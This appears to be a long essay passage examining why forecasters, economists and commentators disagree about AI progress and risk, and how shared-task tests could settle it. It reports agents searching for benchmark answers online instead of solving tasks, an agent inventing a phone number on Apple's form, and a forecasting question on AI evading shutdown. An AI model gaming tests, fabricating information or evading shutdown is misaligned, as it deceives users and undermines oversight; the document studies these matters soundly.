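In another of the report's examples, one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both think it is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2030 they will agree almost completely. If the real participants had disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve in the next few years, some of their cruxes should have worked like this.

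Arithmetic explains part of the poor result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, so the sceptics could not have expected any question to move them far. The participants also judged the questions one at a time, and several surprising answers together might have a larger effect.

It is also unclear how well people know what would change their minds. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or more costly than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers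 were paying attention.

### What the two sides expected AI to do

A low opinion of AI's abilities doesn't fully explain the sceptics' views. The table gives each group's median forecast for whether AI will have several abilities by 2030, and its median estimates of the risk of catastrophe if AI does or doesn't have each one by then.

| Ability by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / if no: concerned | Risk if yes / if no: sceptics |
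|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| Solve one of a list of famous open mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Forecast better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
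| Replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

On code and mathematics, the sceptics expected slightly more of AI than the concerned group did. The groups differed more about robots, and most about whether AI would be able to escape human control. For the first four abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would have stayed at or below 0.2% whichever answer proved correct.

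Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. This appears to have answered the mathematics question, which included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely, but neither had expected it to matter much to their dispute. By their 2023 estimates, it should leave the sceptics at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 20%, almost exactly where they finished the project. Participants spent ten minutes or less on most of these forecasts, though, and may have reacted differently when it happened.

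### Different views of how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

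The two groups also divided the problem into steps differently. Many sceptics listed things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. With five such things, each having a 25% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 0.1%. Some concerned participants listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. With three of these, each having a 90% chance, the risk is about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to the two groups' actual estimates, and no single step in either list looks unreasonable.

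Neither group gave much weight to what the other group thought. One crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Aumann's theorem requires people to treat each other's opinions as evidence, and these participants mostly did so only with people who already reasoned as they did.

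Calling these differences "worldviews" may go too far, however. Another commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group may rely on long theoretical arguments because it is predicting something that has never happened. The sceptics can point to the historical record, but anyone who expects a break with it has to explain why that break will come. Researchers would have to watch the two groups argue about something other than AI to find out whether they really differ in how they reason.

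### What a dispute about catastrophe can show about progress

The collaboration tests the sampling hypothesis only indirectly, because the participants argued about catastrophe rather than AI progress. Someone can think that AI is improving very quickly and still expect people to keep it under control. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

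That agreement allows for very different timelines, since one person could expect powerful AI in 2030 and another in 2095. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. One reason the sceptics gave was that a "long tail" of important tasks might still need people even after AI had mastered 95% of cognitive work, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical abilities to take longer. So the groups did disagree about tasks, but mainly about how much the last few would matter, which they could not have settled by watching AI write code.

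The groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

The participants exchanged far more arguments than evidence. Nobody gave both groups the same set of tasks and had them watch AI attempt them, and the outcomes for 2100 aren't known yet. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people who started with different priors got little new information from reading each other's comments. If neither side received much evidence, the fact that their views barely moved doesn't show how resistant their priors were to evidence. The institute also chose only 22 people,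 and selected them because they disagreed strongly. The project therefore supports the prior hypothesis most strongly for questions about the distant future, where different task samples were never a very plausible explanation for the disagreement.

### Economists and the speed of AI progress

A larger survey comes closer to separating beliefs about AI from beliefs about its consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

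Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. They then forecast economic growth overall and in each scenario. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

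Karger and colleagues pooled economists' forecasts and broke down the variance to find out where the economists disagreed. Drawing a growth rate at random from this pool means picking a scenario, then an economist, then one of the growth rates that economist considers possible in that scenario. The result can vary for four reasons.

| Source of variation in forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share of variance |
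|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure about the pace | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about the pace | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. About 98% of the disagreement is about how AI will affect the economy at a given pace of AI progress.

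Economists do disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in its probability changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself differ more, with lower and upper quartiles of 2.9% and 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

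The 0.3% is so small because the economists agree that even very capable AI would have fairly modest effects. If they had all expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have changed their forecasts by 1.3 points.

### The opposite conclusion from published forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts by economists and others and reached the opposite view. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how quickly AI would become more capable, and much less over how quickly businesses would adopt it or how well it could replace human services.

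Published forecasts cover an enormous range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the economists Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, and Anton Korinek, who has published scenarios in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. The article's first explanation is that they disagree about which kinds of work AI can do. The contrast is a little unfair, because Korinek's scenarios describe what would follow from certain assumptions, and he may not think them likely. But it shows how similar economic theory can lead to very different numbers if one person is thinking of a few office tasks and another is thinking of nearly all human work.

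Cunningham and Karger et al. may both be right about the people they studied. Some well-known forecasts come from people with extreme views about AI, who differ greatly over what it will be able to do. Economists recruited largely through their publications and departments agree more about AI's future capabilities, so their other disagreements account for more of the variance in their forecasts. Karger et al. accept that their sample may not include the most extreme believers in rapid progress. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

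### Different pictures of the same scenario

A more serious problem, which Karger and colleagues raise themselves, is that each scenario combined abilities in research, programming, creative work and robotics, and respondents chose whichever fitted best overall. Two economists could therefore both be thinking of "rapid progress" but picture AI that is good at different things.

Suppose that office work and physical work each make up half of the economy, and that AI adds two percentage points to annual growth in whatever work it masters. One economist takes the rapid scenario literally and pictures AI that masters both kinds of work. Another pictures excellent software but clumsy robots, so that AI masters only office work. The first expects AI to add two points to overall growth and the second expects one, although they agree completely about the economics. The whole difference would count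 in the survey as disagreement about economic effects, even though it arises because they have different tasks in mind.

Karger and colleagues doubt that this happened often. When respondents' written reasons departed from the scenarios, they usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That shared direction is reassuring, but respondents could still have differed a lot in how much faster or slower they assumed progress would be. If half of the 16.1% came from respondents picturing the same scenario differently, views about what AI can do and views about how it will affect the economy would contribute about equally to the disagreement.

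The decomposition also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so economists' disagreement about which of the two is more likely is also counted as disagreement about effects. The lower and upper quartiles of their probabilities for the slow scenario were 17% and 60%, and their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 0.6 percentage points apart. Moving from the lower quartile to the upper would therefore change a growth forecast by about a quarter of a point. That is twice as much as disagreement about the rapid scenario, but still modest compared with the full point between the quartiles of their overall growth forecasts.

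The problem is worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Disagreement about effects at a given pace accounts for 39.7% of the variance in forecasts of how many Americans will be working or looking for work in 2050. Some of that disagreement could easily be about how much AI will improve in the twenty years after the scenarios end.

Even with these problems, the survey is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the sampling hypothesis. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public presumably see AI do different things, yet each group's median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%. In their written reasons, the economists relied heavily on past growth, slow adoption and an ageing population, and someone could watch AI succeed at many more tasks without learning anything about these factors.

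### What two opposing camps could agree on

Two of the best-known accounts of AI's future, the *AI 2027* scenario and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*.

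Both camps expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had yet solved how to align it with human intentions, and that governments needed to understand the industry better. They even agreed that AI would remain a "normal technology" until someone built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and adopted in the near future.

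They still disagreed about whether that was likely to happen soon. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI could do AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expected obstacles outside the laboratory to keep change gradual.

When members of the two camps wrote the statement together, they agreed about the near future but disagreed about what would follow from it, and the camps were still far apart in November 2026. If either camp had simply overlooked the tasks that impressed or disappointed the other, writing the statement together should have removed much of the disagreement. How they generalize from tasks therefore seems to matter more than which tasks they have seen. However, the people who wrote the statement were looking for common ground, and because they write for a living about AI's strengths and weaknesses, they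 are much less likely than a casual user to have missed half of the evidence.

### Causal premises in podcast debates

*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 study, analyzed arguments about AI on a popular podcast to find the source of such disputes. The researchers used language models to break the speakers' reasoning into premises about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. People who have seen AI attempt different tasks should disagree mainly about facts, such as whether AI can already do a certain job. If they judge progress by different mixes of tasks, they should often disagree about definitions.

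The researchers found that the main disputes were about causes. Speakers disagreed about AI's potential to destroy humanity because they differed over whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want or it will develop behaviour that nobody planned. They disagreed about jobs because they differed over whether theories based on earlier technologies apply to AI. Moral values played little part in either dispute.

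This is close to what Rosenberg and colleagues found with a different method, but podcast debates are weaker evidence. Guests usually explain a position they reached long ago, and they may leave out the experiences that led them to it. For example, a programmer who has spent a year watching agents fix their own mistakes might say only that AI research will soon automate itself. That is a causal premise, but he may believe it because of the tasks he has seen.

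## Tests on shared tasks and what they could settle

The forecasters, economists and podcast guests who argued about AI didn't get together to watch it attempt the same tasks. A test both sides could accept would need tasks that neither had picked to suit its case, and a standard for success agreed on beforehand. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test, but nobody seems to have combined them.

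### Getting an app into the App Store

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, introduced CRUX, a project in which researchers from universities, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations give agents long, messy real-world tasks and closely study what happens. They argue that benchmarks can make AI look both better and worse than it is. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, and test questions can leak into training data. Narayanan (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reported on 21,730 agent runs and found that in some of them the agent searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

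On the other hand, an agent may fail a benchmark task because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, or because the researchers could afford only a small budget for each of several hundred tasks. All of these problems can affect the same score, so an optimist and a sceptic can both have good reasons to dismiss it.

In the first CRUX experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing code, it had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through Apple's review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was the agent's fault because it couldn't find login details it already had.

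The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of this went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being asked, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. The run would be a success to someone who wanted to know whether AI could get an app published, but perhaps not to someone who wanted a well-made app.

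Kapoor and colleagues describe a sharper example of the same problem. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The finished compiler could handle the core of the Linux operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, and critics saw how far it fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both groups were judging the same compiler, so sharing tasks may not bring opponents closer together if they haven't agreed on a standard.

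### Agents attempt unpublished research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the standard in advance, using one from science. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

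They used two papers. One is about whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credit for experiments. The authors rejected both of the resulting papers.

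| Authors' score | Personality traits | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed the authors, who thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The authors also found a few minor results interesting.

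But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and neither started over. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit. The agent working on tables of data tried several detection signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The author reviewing it called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

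There are reasons to be careful with these results. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some members of the core team are known for thinking that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. But a blind reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too, because the experiments were so weak. When the team repeated the work on tables of data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software, nearly all the same failures appeared, although this agent overspent early instead of underspending.

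### What a single result can show

One success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do something, as when an agent got an app through Apple's review. But it shows very little about how often the agent would succeed. An agent with a true success rate of only 5% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its one attempt, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only rates below 5%. Five successes in five attempts rule out rates below 55%, and twenty in twenty rule out rates below 86%.

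Failures provide equally limited evidence. Without other information, two rejections in two attempts rule out only success rates above 78%. The detailed reviews justify a lower estimate, because a paper with basic flaws in its reasoning is weaker evidence of ability than one that narrowly misses the standard.

How the attempt became public also matters. If a company makes twenty attempts at a task on which its agent succeeds 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to announce. This is one reason Kirgis and colleagues didn't submit the agents' papers for ordinary peer review, where a developer could send in many papers and mention only the accepted ones. Peer review is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

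People who want to rely on an agent need different evidence from people who want to know what is possible. In *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026), Microsoft describes a test that checks the records an agent leaves behind and measures whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of doing that.

Even a single case can be informative if people made very different predictions about it. Before the shadow evaluations, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The median was 30%, but two people said 10% or less and one said 95%. A failure is 18 times as likely if the chance of success is 10% than if it is 95%, so someone who had been undecided between those two forecasts should now strongly favour the lower one, at least for these models and this kind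 of research. But the survey took place before the experiments, so it can't show whether the results changed anyone's opinion of AI progress.

### Drawing tasks from an agreed list

To estimate how often AI succeeds, the two sides need many tasks, drawn from a list they both consider fair. The best-known candidate is OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and most of the work activities that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

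Human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% and its Pro version 74.1%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. Those scores are from December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

The newest scores come from GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs and a language model grades. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866 points, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a fixed rating of 1600, and 51% of those with Muse Wonder Full. But the ratings don't measure how often the models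 match a professional, which is what people arguing about AI progress would most like to know. Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report the automatically graded results even though OpenAI designed GDPval for expert graders.

OpenAI accepts that the list is incomplete. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, the company plans tests that cover more industries and work that requires going back and forth with others. The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops agent software, complains more broadly that benchmarks are tidier than real workplaces. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the foundation's alternative, ShellBench, which gives agents short requests and a realistic clutter of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, agents running leading models failed to finish four in ten of its 100 tasks.

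The choice of tasks can make a large difference. Two months before GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on GDPval, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses professionals' work and human judges. An optimist would accept GDPval as the agreed list of tasks, but a sceptic would prefer the Remote Labor Index.

If a shared test samples the same number of tasks of each kind and reports a separate success rate for each kind, everyone can apply their own weights afterwards. The optimist and the sceptic then have to agree only on which kinds of task to include, not on how much each kind matters.

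### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks needed to estimate a success rate to within a margin *d* is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the true success rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The number is largest when *p* is 50%, and for a margin of 10 percentage points it is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

GDPval's 220 public tasks are enough to estimate an overall success rate to within about 7 points. But with five tasks per occupation, the margin of error for lawyers or nurses alone is about 44 points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Estimating the rate for each of the 44 occupations to within 10 points would take over 4,200 tasks. Giving an agent the same task many times is no substitute for more tasks, because an agent may always pass one task and always fail another of the same length,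 as METR's results for GPT-5 showed.

Some kinds of task would be very expensive to test this way. Shadow evaluations of 96 papers, with the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, could cost $288,000 excluding the experiments, and each paper would need an author willing to spend days on the review. By comparison, building and submitting 96 simple apps at $25 each would cost only $2,400.

Opponents whose predictions are far apart need fewer tasks. Suppose the sceptic predicts that AI will succeed on 40% of some kind of task, and the optimist predicts 80%. They would need 96 tasks to measure the success rate fairly precisely, but they can find out which of them was closer with 20. They agree that 13 or more successes will count for the optimist. If the sceptic is right, there is a 2% chance that the result will favour the optimist, and if the optimist is right, there is a 3% chance that it will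 favour the sceptic.

### Studies that change what people see

A test on shared tasks would show who was right about AI, but not necessarily why people disagreed. To find out why, researchers have to change what people see and measure their opinions before and after.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used shared arguments instead of shared tasks. In March 2026, Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to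 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | −4 points |

People who already knew the subject changed their estimates least. Both explanations predict this, because these people may have heard the arguments before or may have held firmer priors. The experts' average fell only because two of the ten lowered their estimates.

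A more surprising result is that people with different levels of familiarity had similar opinions beforehand and moved apart during the event. If newcomers had only been missing what the experts knew, hearing it should have brought them closer to the experts' opinion, but they already held a similar opinion and moved away from it. Perhaps the experts knew more of the counterarguments, while the newcomers heard a one-sided set of arguments because they spent most of the hour with one advocate. The study can't settle this because it had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. It also concerned extinction, and seeing AI do more tasks might not change many people's minds about that.

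Experiments that vary what people see of AI itself have had narrower aims. Dreyfuss and Raux measured parents' trust in one chatbot, and METR, in its first trial, asked developers only how much time AI saved them. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which randomly chosen people get a frontier agent for a month and then say how capable they think AI is in general.

Unlike people in the usage data, participants in such a trial wouldn't choose their own tools. The researchers could randomly give half of them a coding agent and the other half a free chatbot, with similar help in using them. If participants rated AI on a 100-point scale and their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. A large effect would show that different experiences can cause disagreement, even among people who didn't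 choose those experiences. Participants would have to use the tools, though, and a sceptic given a coding agent might never open it.

### A test for opponents to design together

A trial like this can show that experience matters on average, but not why a particular programmer and manager disagree. They could find out by designing a test together:

1. They agree on a list of tasks, sort it into kinds, and decide what counts as success. They also choose a model and a budget.
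2. Each of them writes down how much weight each kind of task deserves in a verdict on AI, predicts the success rate for each kind, and gives an overall verdict.
3. They exchange full records of what they have seen AI do, and revise their predictions.
4. Someone else draws tasks at random from one kind, and both of them watch the agent's attempts. Before they see any other kind, they revise all their predictions again.
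5. They watch the remaining kinds and restate their overall verdicts.

Judges who don't know the predictions should decide which attempts succeeded. For open-ended tasks, they could follow *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved research problems in which each problem's author specifies the grading criteria. Fixed criteria would make it harder to argue afterwards about what the agent should have done, as people did about the compiler.

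In an example with invented numbers, the programmer gives checkable tasks 80% of the weight and the manager gives them 20%. They then watch AI succeed on 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of open-ended ones, and both accept the results.

| | Programmer | Manager | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for checkable tasks | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Prediction for open-ended tasks | 70% | 25% | 45 |
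| Overall verdict before | 86% | 32% | 54 |
| Overall verdict after | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| Verdict after, with equal weights | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Watching the tasks together removed only a third of the gap. The rest comes entirely from their different target mixes and disappears when they use the same weights. A researcher who had asked only for overall verdicts might have attributed it to priors they hadn't revised.

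Other results would suggest other causes. If the two of them agree as soon as they exchange records, they disagreed mainly because of their task samples. If exchanging records changes little, and their predictions for the tasks they are watching converge only slowly, priors are the more likely cause. If they agree about the checkable tasks they have just watched but not about open-ended ones, they have different generalization rules. And if one of them keeps the same overall verdict even after badly wrong predictions, that person may have been judging whether AI is good for society rather than how well it does tasks.

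One pair is only two people, so researchers would need dozens of pairs, preferably including some who already agree. They would also need comparison pairs who wait equally long without exchanging records or watching anything. During the eight-week debate on AI risk in 2023, some participants changed their estimates because of the news, and without a comparison group researchers could easily attribute a change like that to the tasks.

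The shadow evaluations already come close to parts of this design. Kirgis and colleagues recorded predictions, used a standard from outside the project and published the reviews. But they selected the two papers instead of drawing them from a list, and most of the people who made predictions weren't opponents trying to find the source of a disagreement. The team has said it would welcome adversarial collaborations for its next studies.

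### Objections to the results

The losing side could say that the developers had trained their model for the test. This is a reasonable suspicion about any public list of tasks, including the 220 that OpenAI has released. To guard against it, the two sides can agree on the kinds of task and a rule for collecting them, then collect the tasks only after the model's release. They can also use unpublished papers. They could include some public tasks of similar difficulty as well, because a much higher success rate on the public tasks would be a sign of training for the test.

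Disputes about the setup are harder to avoid. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports results on ARC-AGI-3, which requires agents to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. That difference is larger than many of the disagreements a test would be meant to explain.

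The number of tokens a model uses, the small pieces of text it processes, also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reports that the model took the lead on GDPval-AA in February 2026 while using more than four times as many tokens as the previous version. Evaluators also disagree on how to score a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, and evaluators had to choose between counting a failure and letting the older Opus 4.8 answer.

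The right setup depends on the question. An optimist usually wants to know what AI can do with the best tools and plenty of money, while a sceptic wants to know what an ordinary user will get. The two sides could make separate predictions for each setup and run every task in both. The optimist could choose the better-equipped setup, as long as they choose it before the tasks are drawn and use it for every task. The results might show that some of the disagreement is about money or software.

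The results will also go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Kirgis and colleagues used to check their findings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. A sceptic who cites the rejected research papers in December is citing the work of models that newer ones have overtaken. A better model may or may not have the judgement that those agents lacked.

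CRUX plans a new experiment every one or two months, according to Princeton University. The evidence goes out of date about that quickly. Findings about why people disagree should stay valid longer than the success rates. If the programmer and the manager learn that they weighted the kinds of task differently, that will still be true after the next release. They could also predict how much the next model will improve on each kind of task, and repeat the test with new tasks when it comes out. After two or three releases, they would have a record of whose predictions about the pace of progress had been more accurate.
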